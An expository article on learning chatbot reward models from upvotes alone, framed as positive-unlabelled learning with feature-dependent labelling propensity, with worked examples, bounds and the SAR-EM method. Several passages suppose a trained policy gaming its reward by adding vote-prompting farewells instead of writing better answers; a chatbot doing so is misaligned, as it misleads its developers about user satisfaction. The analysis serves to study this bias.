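# Learning a reward model from upvotes alone: positive-unlabelled learning with feature-dependent labelling, and where it fails

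## What an upvote tells a reward model, and what it leaves out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would find the response. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that score well. Most reward models are trained on the judgements of people paid to compare responses. Everyday chatbot use also produces much cheaper data, such as upvotes, heart reactions and copied answers, and some developers have trained reward models on it.

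An upvote is evidence that somebody approved of a response, but a missing upvote may mean either that the user disliked the response or that they liked it and did not vote. Learning from upvotes is therefore a case of positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which means learning to tell positives from negatives when some positives are labelled and no negatives are. The simplest version of the theory assumes that every positive is equally likely to be labelled. Users, however, often upvote some kinds of good response and rarely upvote others, so a theory of upvotes has to let the chance of a vote vary with the features of the response.

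### How human judgements train a chatbot

Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first release of ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human judgements of responses and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they have the language model generate new responses, score them with the reward model, and use the scores to update the language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar account of the last step for ChatGPT, in which each update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers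 a program can check.

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it is a rule for choosing responses. Its objective is to maximize the average score of its own responses, usually minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Errors in the reward model matter more here than in an ordinary prediction task. If the reward model slightly overrates one style of response, training pushes the policy toward that style, and the resulting chatbot may use it constantly.

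For the judgements themselves, the usual format is the pairwise comparison. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, converts these picks into scores. It gives each response i a score r_i and sets

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change the probabilities. Every comparison identifies a loser as well as a winner, because the labeller's job is to judge each pair. This labelling is expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000, with deliveries spread over several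 weeks.

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. Collecting this feedback requires neither a second response for comparison nor a paid labeller. Few users press either button, and those who do may be unusual, but the data include both known successes and known failures, and some algorithms can train directly on ratings of single responses. OpenAI has used both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and observes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

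Positive-only feedback can record approval but not disapproval. Examples include heart reactions and copying, since a user who dislikes an answer cannot "un-copy" it. The easiest way to use such data is to label responses without feedback as zero. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this to train a reward model on heart reactions at Meta. Such a model estimates how likely a response is to get a vote. This may also estimate how likely people are to like the response, depending on what leads them to vote.

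### Two probabilities behind one vote

Let X be the features of an exchange (the prompt and the response). Let Y equal 1 if the user likes the response and 0 if not, and let S equal 1 if the user upvotes it and 0 if not. The developer's logs record X and S for every exchange, but they don't record Y directly. The theory assumes that users never upvote a response they dislike, so S = 1 implies Y = 1, while S = 0 leaves Y unknown. This is an idealisation, since some upvotes are accidental or sarcastic.

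Three rates describe what happens to responses with given features x:

- the liking rate, η(x) = P(Y=1 | x), is the probability that a user likes such a response;
- the labelling propensity, e(x) = P(S=1 | Y=1, x), is the probability that a user who likes such a response votes for it;
- the upvote rate, s(x) = P(S=1 | x), is the probability that such a response gets a vote.

The liking rate usually lies strictly between 0 and 1, because two people can disagree about the same answer to the same question, and one person can feel differently about it on different days.

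Users who dislike a response never vote for it, so every vote comes from a user who likes it. A user likes the response with probability η(x) and, having liked it, votes with probability e(x). The chance that both happen is the product of the two:

s(x) = η(x)·e(x).

The logs allow a developer to estimate the left-hand side. The reward model is supposed to supply the first factor on the right.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the same split to copied answers in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. In their formulation, a copy occurs only if the user likes the answer and also acts on it. They point out that the tendency to act differs greatly between kinds of conversation. People who ask a factual question often copy a satisfying answer into their notes, whereas people in open-ended conversation rarely copy anything, however pleased they are. A reward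 model trained to treat copying as liking would therefore undervalue good open-ended conversation.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the problem. Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses. Half are kind A, which is correct and plain, and half are kind B, which ends with a warm farewell like the "Bye! Sending Love!" that Han and colleagues encountered. The counts are as follows.

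| | A: correct, plain | B: warm farewell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rate, η | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Labelling propensity, e | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Upvote rate, s = η·e | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Responses that users like | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Upvotes | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Responses that users like without voting | 396,000 | 190,000 |

Users like A twice as often as B, but users who like B are five times as likely to vote as users who like A, so B collects 2.5 times as many votes. A reward model that predicts votes accurately will score B above A, and a policy trained on those scores will shift from correct answers toward farewells. More data would not help, because the vote counts are already exact.

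Silence, meanwhile, is nearly worthless as evidence of dislike. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a user liked a response without voting for it is

P(Y=1 | S=0, x) = η(x)·(1 − e(x)) / (1 − η(x)·e(x)).

For A this comes to 0.798, compared with 0.8 before taking the vote into account. For B it is 0.388, compared with 0.4. When almost nobody votes, the absence of a vote barely changes the estimate. A developer who counted all 986,000 responses without an upvote as failures would be wrong about 586,000 of them.

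### Where the assumptions came from

The problem is older than chatbots. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, formally modelled learning from positive and unlabelled examples and showed that such learning requires extra information about the underlying distribution. Liu, Lee and colleagues described an early application to text classification in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*. They started with documents on one topic and a large mixed pile, and tried to find the documents in the pile on that topic. The name "PU learning" appeared in the early 2000s, according to Bekker and Davis's survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2020).

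The notation of S and Y goes back to Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They wanted to extend a database of about 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. A biologist asked for proteins that do not belong in the database could only answer "all other proteins", but these included the missing proteins they wanted to find. Earlier work had treated the labelled examples as a given set. Elkan and Noto treated the labelling as a random variable, which let them state exactly what they were assuming about it.

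They assume that labels are *selected completely at random* (SCAR), meaning that every positive has the same chance of a label. In the notation above, e(x) equals a constant c for all x. For example, a restaurant might pick one table in ten by lottery each evening, ask the diners there whether they enjoyed their meal, and write down the names of those who did. Each happy diner has a 10% chance of appearing on the list, whatever they ordered, so the list is a fair sample of the happy diners.

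Under SCAR, the upvote rate is c·η(x), the liking rate scaled down by a constant c. Elkan and Noto concluded that dividing the upvote rate by c recovers the liking rate, and that c isn't needed to rank examples, because both rates give the same order. Training a policy mostly requires knowing which of several responses is better, so under SCAR a reward model that simply predicts upvotes would be enough.

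Responses A and B break the assumption, so applying it to them gives wrong estimates. Suppose the developer knows from an accurate separate survey that users like 60% of responses overall. The overall upvote rate is 1.4%, so the developer computes c = 0.014 / 0.6, or about 0.023. Dividing each response's upvote rate by c yields a liking rate of 0.34 for A and 0.86 for B. The average of these estimates is correct, but each one is far off, and they rank B above A even though users like A more.

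Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, proposed a weaker condition called *selected at random* (SAR), under which a positive's chance of being labelled depends only on its observed features. The function e(x) gives this chance, which can vary between examples. They borrowed the idea from causal inference, where a "propensity score" is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives a treatment. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, developed the theory further and named people's online "likes" as one source of biased labels.

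Their everyday example is medical records, which list only the illnesses that doctors have diagnosed. Patients must visit a doctor to get a diagnosis. SCAR fails because severe symptoms make a visit more likely, and social and economic circumstances also affect who goes. SAR holds if the record also describes the symptoms and circumstances, and if nothing else affects which sick patients are diagnosed.

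When SAR holds and e(x) is known, we can correct for uneven labelling by counting each labelled positive as 1/e(x) positives in total, most of them unlabelled. An upvote on a response of kind A then counts as 100 likes, and an upvote on kind B as 20. The 4,000 votes for A become 400,000 likes and the 10,000 for B become 200,000, so A ranks above B again. A hospital with a written protocol for testing patients may know its e(x), but a chatbot developer ordinarily doesn't and has only the vote counts.

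### Can the choice to vote be ignored?

A more basic doubt would remain even if the developer knew the voting rate for every kind of response. SAR attributes all variation in voting to the features, which for a chatbot are the text of the exchange. But whether a person votes can also depend on things about them that the text does not record. Suppose two users receive the same farewell and both like it, so both count as Y = 1. One finds it pleasant and closes the window, while the other is having a bad week, is touched, and leaves a heart. The vote reflects the stronger feeling, or perhaps the user's loneliness, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two users.

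According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), users tend to leave feedback because something delighted them or, far more often, because something broke, so whether an exchange gets a label depends on the quality being measured. In one deployment the paper cites, the quality estimate was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. That feedback included complaints, which upvotes alone don't record, so they need not bias the estimate in the same direction.

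Statisticians call labelling *ignorable* if, given the observed features, it carries no further information about how much people like a response. For upvotes, the observed features are the text of the exchange. If voting is ignorable given that text, the text determines how much each vote should count. Otherwise, two upvotes on identical text may deserve different weights, and a correction based only on the text will at best be right on average.

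## The lowest achievable error when labelling rates are known

If voting is ignorable given the text and the developer knows the labelling propensity for every kind of response, the lowest achievable error is the same as if every user had reported their opinion. This holds even though the logs contain no recorded dislikes and very few votes. Missing votes still bias a learner that treats them as dislikes, and they increase the amount of data that a correct learner needs.

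### The Bayes risk

A classifier is a rule g that predicts from the features x whether a user will like a response. Its risk is its error rate, R(g) = P(g(X) ≠ Y). For responses with liking rate η(x), the prediction "liked" is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and the prediction "disliked" is wrong with probability η(x). The best rule makes whichever prediction is less often wrong, so it predicts "liked" exactly when η(x) is at least 1/2. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes risk:

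R* = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))].

The Bayes risk comes entirely from people disagreeing about the same text. The formula contains neither the votes S nor the propensity e(x), so the risk would stay the same if users stopped voting.

The excess risk of a rule g is R(g) − R*. Each response on which g disagrees with the Bayes classifier adds |2η(x) − 1| to the average, which ranges from almost zero when users are split about evenly on the response to almost one when nearly everyone likes it.

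In the example of the plain correct answers (A, liked 80% of the time) and the warm farewells (B, liked 40% of the time), the Bayes classifier predicts that users like A and dislike B. It is wrong on 20% of A and 40% of B, and since the two kinds are equally common, the Bayes risk is 0.3. A naive classifier, trained to predict votes and cut off at 1/2, predicts "disliked" for everything because the upvote rates are only 0.008 for A and 0.020 for B. The SCAR correction estimates liking rates of 0.34 for A and 0.86 for B, so it wrongly predicts that users dislike A and like B.

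| Rule | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | liked | disliked | 0.3 | 0 |
| Everything liked | liked | liked | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Naive classifier | disliked | disliked | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| SCAR-corrected classifier | disliked | liked | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The SCAR-corrected classifier does worse than a coin toss. Lowering the naive classifier's cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. B has the higher upvote rate, so any cut-off low enough to admit A also admits B, and the lowest error achievable from the upvote rate alone is 0.4, which comes from predicting "liked" every time.

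### When silence can safely count as dislike

Treating silence as dislike is sometimes harmless. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out when a classifier that is optimal for wrong labels is also optimal for the true ones. They allow errors in both directions. Let ρ₀(x) be the probability that a true negative carries a positive label, and ρ₁(x) the probability that a true positive carries a negative label. The two optimal classifiers agree at x if ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1 and

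(ρ₁ − ρ₀) / [(2η − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)] < 1.

With upvotes, a disliked response never gets a positive label, so ρ₀ = 0, and a liked response goes unlabelled with probability ρ₁ = 1 − e. Where η is below 1/2, the left-hand side is zero or negative and the condition always holds. Where η is above 1/2, it rearranges to e(x) > 1/(2η(x)). The same answer follows directly from the upvote rate: the naive classifier predicts "liked" when η(x)·e(x) ≥ 1/2, so it matches the Bayes classifier if

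e(x) ≥ 1/(2η(x)) wherever η(x) ≥ 1/2.

Even a response that everybody likes needs a propensity of at least 0.5. One that 80% of users like needs 0.625, and one that 55% like needs 0.91. The propensity of A is 0.01.

*Risk Bounds for Positive-Unlabeled Learning Under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Coudray, Keribin and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to expect the condition to fail in positive-unlabelled problems generally. Labelling takes effort, so people usually label only a small fraction of the positives. Also, the positives that are hardest to classify need the highest propensity to meet the condition, but they tend to have the lowest.

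Wrong labels are not always so damaging. In one simulation, Cannings and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random, in a problem where the Bayes risk was 7.0%. With large samples, nearest neighbours and support vector machines came close to the Bayes risk, but linear discriminant analysis did not. They also proved that certain kinds of label noise near the decision boundary make nearest-neighbour classifiers more accurate. These results do not justify ignoring the missing votes and relying on a large sample, because the simulation's errors went in both directions and affected a minority of each class. Among liked responses of kind A, 99% carry the wrong label, and every error makes a liked response look disliked.

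### Reweighting the votes

A developer who knows e(x) can remove the bias by changing the weights in training. Let L₁ be the cost of a model's prediction if the user liked the response, and L₀ its cost if the user did not. With full labels, the average cost of the model on responses with features x would be

η·L₁ + (1 − η)·L₀.

Treating silence as dislike gives s·L₁ + (1 − s)·L₀ instead, with the upvote rate s in place of the liking rate. Bekker and colleagues correct this by entering each upvoted response twice, once as a positive with weight 1/e and once as a negative with weight 1 − 1/e, which is zero or less. Each silent response enters once, as a negative with weight 1. The expected cost at x is then

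s·[(1/e)·L₁ + (1 − 1/e)·L₀] + (1 − s)·L₀.

Substituting s = η·e turns the first term into η·L₁ + (η·e − η)·L₀, and the last term into (1 − η·e)·L₀. The η·e·L₀ terms cancel, leaving η·L₁ + (1 − η)·L₀, which is the expected loss under full labels. Averaging over all x gives the true risk, so the weighted estimate is unbiased.

Each upvote on A represents 100 likes, 99 of which are among the silent responses and so are counted as dislikes. The weight of −99 subtracts them. Subtracting 396,000 from A's 496,000 silent responses leaves 100,000 dislikes, and subtracting 190,000 from B's 490,000 leaves 300,000. These are the true numbers of dislikes, even though none were recorded.

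Causal inference has a simpler method, which weights each observed case by the inverse of its probability of being observed. It can't be used here because disliked responses can never be labelled, and no finite weight can make up for cases that are never observed. For the same reason, every kind of liked response needs a propensity above zero. If users never upvote some kind of response, however much they like it, the weighted risk treats every response of that kind as disliked.

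Another approach is to fill in the missing labels with the model's own estimates and minimize the resulting expected cost. Bekker and colleagues show that this cost estimate is biased and has a degenerate solution. A model that predicts "liked" with certainty for everything also fills in every missing label as "liked", so its expected cost is zero.

The weighted risk is unbiased for a rule chosen without looking at the votes, but training uses the votes to choose the rule, so the estimate can be far too low. Suppose a very flexible model memorizes the log, predicting "liked" for each upvoted response and "disliked" for each silent one. Every upvote on A then contributes −99 to the total, every upvote on B contributes −19, and the silent responses contribute nothing. The estimated error rate is −0.586. The true error rate on the same million responses is 0.586, since the model misses all 586,000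 likes that came without a vote. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that unbiased estimates of this type often have high variance and can go negative in practice, which has led researchers to add corrections that prevent negative values. A large neural network is flexible enough to memorize the log in this way, so a developer who used the weights without such a correction could end up with a model that had mostly memorized which responses were upvoted.

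Published formulas also differ in how they assume the data arose. In a vote log, the labelled positives and the silent responses come from the same batch. Many PU methods instead assume two separate samples, one of positives and one of unlabelled examples representing the whole population. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, show that applying a two-sample formula to a single batch biases the risk, because removing the labelled positives leaves a smaller share of positives in the unlabelled data than the formula assumes. The discrepancy is small when votes are sparse. In the A and B example, users like 60% of all responses and 59.4% of the silent ones. If half of all likes produced a vote, users would like only 43% of the silent responses, and the choice of formula would matter greatly.

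### How much data sparse votes cost

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy, and weights of 100 and −99 make it so. Coudray and colleagues worked out how quickly a classifier that minimizes the weighted risk approaches the Bayes risk. Their theorem requires that:

- labelling is selected at random (SAR), with a known propensity for every labelled item and no propensity below some minimum e_m > 0;
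- the Bayes classifier is among the rules the learner can choose from, and this set of rules has finite VC dimension V, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the rules can classify in every possible way;
- the liking rate stays away from 1/2, with |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every x and some h > 0.

Under these conditions, with n responses in the log, the expected excess risk is at most a fixed constant times the smaller of

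V / (n·e_m·h) · (1 + log max(n·h²/V, 1)) and √(V / (n·e_m)).

The first expression applies when users mostly agree about each response, so that h is large, and the second applies when users are split nearly evenly on many responses. Setting e_m = 1 gives the standard bounds for fully labelled data, so missing labels multiply the first bound by 1/e_m and the second by 1/√e_m.

The developer needs to know the propensities only of labelled items, because a response without an upvote gets a weight of 1 whatever its propensity. Even this requires knowing how readily users upvote the kinds of response that received upvotes, which a vote log does not record.

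Suppose every liked response has a propensity of 0.002. Ignoring the logarithm, a million logged responses then give the same guarantee as about 2,000 fully labelled ones. If users like 60% of responses, the million will contain about 1,200 upvotes. Matching 10,000 fully labelled responses would take five million logged ones. For a fixed number of logged responses, the bound on excess risk is 22 times higher than with full labels in the hard case and 500 times higher in the easy case.

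The bound depends on the minimum propensity, so the guarantee can require many more responses even when the mean is still 0.002. Suppose half of the liked responses have a propensity of 0.0038 and the other half 0.0002. The mean and the expected number of votes are unchanged, but the same guarantee now requires 50 million responses instead of five million.

This part of the bound may be too pessimistic. In one step of the proof, the noise depends on the average of 1 + 4η(1 − e)/e over the responses on which two classifiers disagree, and Coudray and colleagues then replace e with its minimum. This expression is about 318 for A and 31 for B. If low-propensity responses were a small share of the log, the average would be much lower than the worst case. Coudray and colleagues leave open what happens when a few responses fall below e_m.

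Coudray and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that a better algorithm can't in general avoid the larger error that low propensities cause. When the propensity is constant, for every method that learns from the labels there is a distribution that meets the assumptions and on which the excess risk is at least of order (V − 1)/(n·e_m·h) in the easy case and √((V − 1)/(n·e_m)) in the hard case. This matches the upper bound except for constants and the logarithm. The result extends to varying propensities if the learner's rules are flexible enough among responses whose propensity is close to the minimum.

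The theorem is more informative about scaling than about any particular reward model. It assumes that training finds the exact minimizer of the error count, which is computationally very hard, whereas neural network training minimizes a smoother loss. It also assumes that the propensities are known exactly.

Silence is not worthless, however, when the rates are known. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared error bounds for learning from positive and unlabelled data with bounds for learning from positives and negatives. They assumed separate samples, constant propensity and a known overall rate of positives, π. The bound for unlabelled data is the tighter one when

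π/√n₊ + 1/√n_u < (1 − π)/√n₋,

where n₊, n_u and n₋ are the numbers of positive, unlabelled and negative examples. With π = 0.6, 10,000 upvotes and a million unlabelled responses, the inequality holds as long as the alternative is fewer than about 3,300 recorded dislikes. These are comparisons between upper bounds, so they don't establish which classifier would do better on a given dataset, but they do suggest that a large pile of unlabelled responses can substitute for a modest number of thumbs-down ratings. That depends on the votes being a fair sample of the likes.

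Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, do not assume that the learner knows π. They study separate samples and, for SAR labelling, cases in which some available rule makes no errors. In those cases, the number of labelled positives needed grows as 1/r, where r compares the distribution of the labelled positives with that of all positives. In the example, kind A supplies 67% of the likes but 29% of the votes, a ratio of 0.43. The penalty, when counted in votes instead of logged responses, therefore comes more from uneven voting than from rare voting.

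People disagree about responses, though, so no rule is free of errors. For this harder case, Mansouri and Ben-David prove a limit that applies even when propensity is constant. A learner that doesn't know π and makes no further assumptions can guarantee only that its error is at most max(π, 1 − π)/min(π, 1 − π) times that of the best available rule. With π = 0.6 the factor is 1.5, so if the best rule has an error of 0.3, the learner can guarantee only an error of at most 0.45.

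### When the assumed rates are wrong

A developer will usually have an estimate ê(x) of the propensity instead of the true value, obtained from further assumptions or further data. Bekker and colleagues give the resulting bias, defined as the true risk minus the expected estimate:

bias = (1/n) Σ yᵢ·(1 − eᵢ/êᵢ)·(L₁(ŷᵢ) − L₀(ŷᵢ)).

Here yᵢ is 1 if the user liked response i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. Disliked responses add nothing to the sum, so propensities need to be accurate only for liked ones. The bias is also larger when the model's predictions are confident, because L₁ and L₀ then differ more.

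If ê is wrong, the model trains as if the liking rate were η·e/ê. The SCAR correction amounts to using ê = 0.023 for both kinds of response, which is too high for A and too low for B. These weights also bias the developer's estimate of the SCAR-corrected classifier's error rate, which comes out as 0.24 when the true rate is 0.70. The bias formula gives this difference of 0.46.

Bekker and colleagues expect underestimated propensities to do more harm than overestimated ones, because underestimates make the learned model predict too many positives. Underestimates are also a concern because e/ê grows without limit as ê approaches zero. Assuming a propensity of 0.005 for A, half the true value, gives an apparent liking rate of 160%. For classification, though, whether an overestimate or an underestimate is more dangerous depends on the response. A's apparent liking rate falls below 1/2 if the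 developer's estimate exceeds 0.016, an overestimate. B's rises above 1/2 if the estimate falls below 0.04, an underestimate of only 20%, and propensities this small are hard to measure that accurately.

### Ranking answers to the same prompt

For training a policy, the order of the scores matters more than which side of 1/2 they fall on. A model that scores responses by upvote rate puts B above A when η(B)·e(B) > η(A)·e(A), or equivalently when

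e(B)/e(A) > η(A)/η(B).

In the example the left side is 5 and the right side is 2. The closer two responses are in quality, the smaller the difference in propensity needed to reverse their ranking. If users like one response 55% of the time and another 50% of the time, the worse response ranks first if its propensity is just over 10% higher. A chatbot's candidate answers to one prompt are often about equally good, so slight differences in how readily people vote could decide many comparisons.

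Uneven voting doesn't always change how responses rank. If users vote more readily for responses they are more likely to like, the upvote rate exaggerates the differences between responses but still ranks them correctly. Some PU methods assume that ranking responses by upvote rate gives the same order as ranking them by the probability that users like them, a condition called invariance of order. In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) count this among the restrictive assumptions of earlier methods.

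Testing the reward model on fresh votes won't reveal a reversal. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. Without negatives, a developer can compare upvoted responses with silent ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that this substitute puts classifiers in the same order as the true AUC when propensity is constant. The order may differ when propensity varies. Ranking A above B has a true AUC of 0.71, and ranking B above A has 0.29. Measured against silent responses, the figures are 0.39 and 0.61, so the developer would choose the wrong model and see a respectable score for it.

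The weights that correct the classification risk also correct the ranking. Kumagai and colleagues derive an AUC risk in which each labelled positive has weight η/s, which equals 1/e. If an outside source supplies η for the labelled items, the developer can estimate s from the log and doesn't need to know the propensity separately. The supplied values don't have to be accurate probabilities, because any strictly increasing function of η leads to the same optimal ranking. Dividing by s removes the effect of voting and leaves a quantity that rises with η. This requirement is much weaker than the exact propensities in Coudray and colleagues' theorem, and it suits a reward model, which mainly has to rank items correctly.

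Some variation in voting does no harm even without a correction. Suppose the propensity is the product of a factor a that depends only on the prompt and a factor b that depends only on the response. For two answers to the same prompt, the ratio of upvote rates is

s₁/s₂ = (η₁·b₁)/(η₂·b₂).

The prompt factor cancels, so if the difference in copying between factual questions and open-ended conversation depends only on the prompt, it distorts comparisons between the two kinds of conversation but not between two replies to the same prompt. Training mostly relies on same-prompt comparisons, because the policy can choose its response but not the user's prompt.

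The cancellation can fail in practice because one reward model covers all prompts. Suppose warm farewells appear mostly in casual chats, where users vote often whatever the response. A model that has not fully learned the effect of the prompt may attribute the upvotes to the farewell, and then reward farewells after factual questions too. The effect of a on training also depends on the scale of the scores. If the score is the upvote rate, a multiplies every score for a prompt, so training pushes the policy harder on prompts whose users vote often, relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the score is the logarithm of the upvote rate, a only adds a constant to every score for that prompt, which does not affect the policy. Reward models trained to predict votes often output log-odds, which are almost the same as the logarithm of the upvote rate when votes are rare.

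The response factor b stays in the comparison on either scale. On the logarithmic scale, B's lower liking rate lowers its score by 0.69 relative to A's, and its higher propensity raises it by 1.61, so B leads by 0.92. A policy trained on these scores can raise them by writing responses that people like more or that prompt satisfied users to vote. Prompting votes, for example by adding a farewell, may well be easier.

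## What upvotes alone can and cannot reveal

Reweighting the votes requires the labelling propensity, which a vote log does not contain. The log determines only the upvote rate s(x), which is the product of the liking rate η(x) and the propensity. If s(x) is above zero, any liking rate from s(x) to 1 fits the votes, with a propensity of s(x)/η(x). The range runs from the case where everyone who likes the response votes for it to the case where everyone likes it but only a fraction s(x) vote. The plain correct answers (A) could therefore have a liking rate anywhere from 0.008 to 1, and the warm farewells (B) anywhere from 0.020 to 1.

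A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. Without further assumptions neither η nor e is identifiable, and a longer log only measures their product more precisely. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) makes the point with the log-likelihood, the standard measure of how well a model fits such data:

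Σ [Sᵢ·ln(e(xᵢ)·η(xᵢ)) + (1 − Sᵢ)·ln(1 − e(xᵢ)·η(xᵢ))].

The two functions appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the fit unchanged. So does exchanging them.

### Two readings of the same votes

The table sets the original numbers for A and B beside an alternative that produces exactly the same votes.

| | A, original | B, original | A, alternative | B, alternative |
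|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking rate, η | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Labelling propensity, e | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Upvote rate, s | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Responses that users like | 400,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Upvotes | 4,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The alternative reverses the original conclusion, because it implies that users like farewells four times as often as plain answers. A developer who trusts the original reading and predicts that users like A and dislike B will have an error rate of 0.3 if that reading is true and 0.8 if the alternative is true. The opposite prediction has error rates of 0.7 and 0.2 in the same two cases.

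A survey of overall satisfaction would distinguish these two readings, since users like 60% of responses in one and 50% in the other. It would not show which response is better. Liking rates of 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, with propensities of 0.02 and 0.025, would make B better and still give 60% overall and the same votes.

Rough knowledge of the propensities can be enough to rank two responses. B receives upvotes at 2.5 times A's rate, so A can be better only if users who like B are more than 2.5 times as likely to upvote as users who like A. In general, if two responses' propensities differ by at most a factor of k, one response is better whenever its upvote rate is more than k times the other's.

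Medical researchers can sometimes measure the propensity directly. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) uses participants identified as positive by either hospital records or a separate assay to estimate how often the records capture a disease. A developer with only a vote log has no such assay and must rely on assumptions.

### If voting depends on only some features

Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features that determine the true class, which is realistic when the labeller can't see or interpret the rest. The developer can then group the logged responses that share the features that affect voting. Within each group the propensity is constant, so ranking its responses by upvote rate puts them in the correct order.

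*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* says this restriction resolves the ambiguity, but it does so only partly. It prevents the two functions from being swapped, because the swapped propensity would depend on features the restriction excludes. But a developer could still double every liking rate in one group and halve that group's propensity, as long as no liking rate exceeds 1. Bekker and colleagues therefore note that each group needs a further assumption to fix its level. If farewells affect voting, A and B belong to different groups and the comparison between them remains unresolved. If the developer assumes that farewells do not affect voting, that assumption decides the comparison in B's favour.

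The restriction narrows the bounds. A group's propensity can't be lower than its highest upvote rate, because some liking rate would then exceed 1. Suppose the upvote rate for farewells averages 0.020 but reaches 0.05 on one topic. If the propensity is the same for all farewells, it is at least 0.05, so users like at most 40% of farewells on average. This rules out the alternative reading.

Bekker and colleagues propose SAR-EM to estimate both functions together. It adapts expectation-maximization, a general method for fitting models when some data are missing. One model predicts liking from all the features, and another predicts voting from the permitted ones.

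1. Fit the liking model with silence counted as dislike, giving the two classes equal total weight. Use its predictions for the silent responses to fit a first voting model.
2. Compute the probability w that the user liked each response. For an upvoted response w is 1, and for a silent one it is η̂·(1 − ê)/(1 − η̂·ê), where η̂ and ê are the current estimates.
3. Refit the liking model with each response entered twice, as liked with weight w and as disliked with weight 1 − w.
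4. Refit the voting model with each response entered once, as a vote or a silence, with weight w. Responses that users probably disliked then have little influence on it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until both the likelihood and the propensities stop changing. The likelihood can level off while the propensities are still moving.

The iteration only finds a pair of functions, η̂ and ê, that fits the upvotes, so any information about which pair is right has to come from the restriction on the voting model. Suppose we apply the procedure to A and B without that restriction, starting every η̂ and ê at 0.5. Step 2 gives each silent response a one-in-three chance of having been liked. The refitted liking rates are 0.339 for A and 0.347 for B, with propensities of 0.024 and 0.058. These already reproduce the upvote rates exactly, so further rounds change nothing. If the procedure starts at either reading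 in the table, it stays there.

Bekker and colleagues tested SAR-EM on eight datasets, adding up to four artificial yes-or-no features that controlled the labelling and specifying those features to the algorithm. It ranked positives above negatives significantly better than two SCAR methods did, and better than treating unlabelled examples as negative. The mean squared error of the estimated propensities was below 0.1 on all but one dataset, and often close to zero. But the true propensities lay between 0.2 and 0.8. A mean squared error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3, which would be far too large to distinguish a propensity of 1% from one of 5%.

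The harder question is which features a developer could leave out. Liu, Yeh and colleagues (2025) object in *Positive and Unlabeled Data* that analysts generally don't know which features qualify, or whether any do. Chatbots add a further difficulty because the same person reads the text, likes it and decides whether to upvote it. A feature that this person doesn't notice will rarely affect whether they like the text or upvote it, and one that they do notice may well affect both. In medicine, by contrast, a patient has a disease whether or not the doctor notices the symptoms, so a feature can affect the disease without affecting the diagnosis.

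### If everyone likes some kind of response

Suppose the propensity is constant and there is some kind of response that every user likes. The upvote rate for that kind then equals the propensity, and no other kind can have a higher rate. The highest upvote rate in the log therefore gives the propensity, and dividing each upvote rate by it gives the corresponding liking rate.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, need only a classifier that can find a region with some positives and no negatives. They train the classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled examples, and look for this region above some cut-off in its score. For each possible cut-off, they divide the share of unlabelled examples above it by the share of labelled positives above it. The smallest ratio, after an allowance for sampling error, is their estimate of the proportion of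 positives among the unlabelled examples. If the region above the chosen cut-off contains negatives, the estimate is too high.

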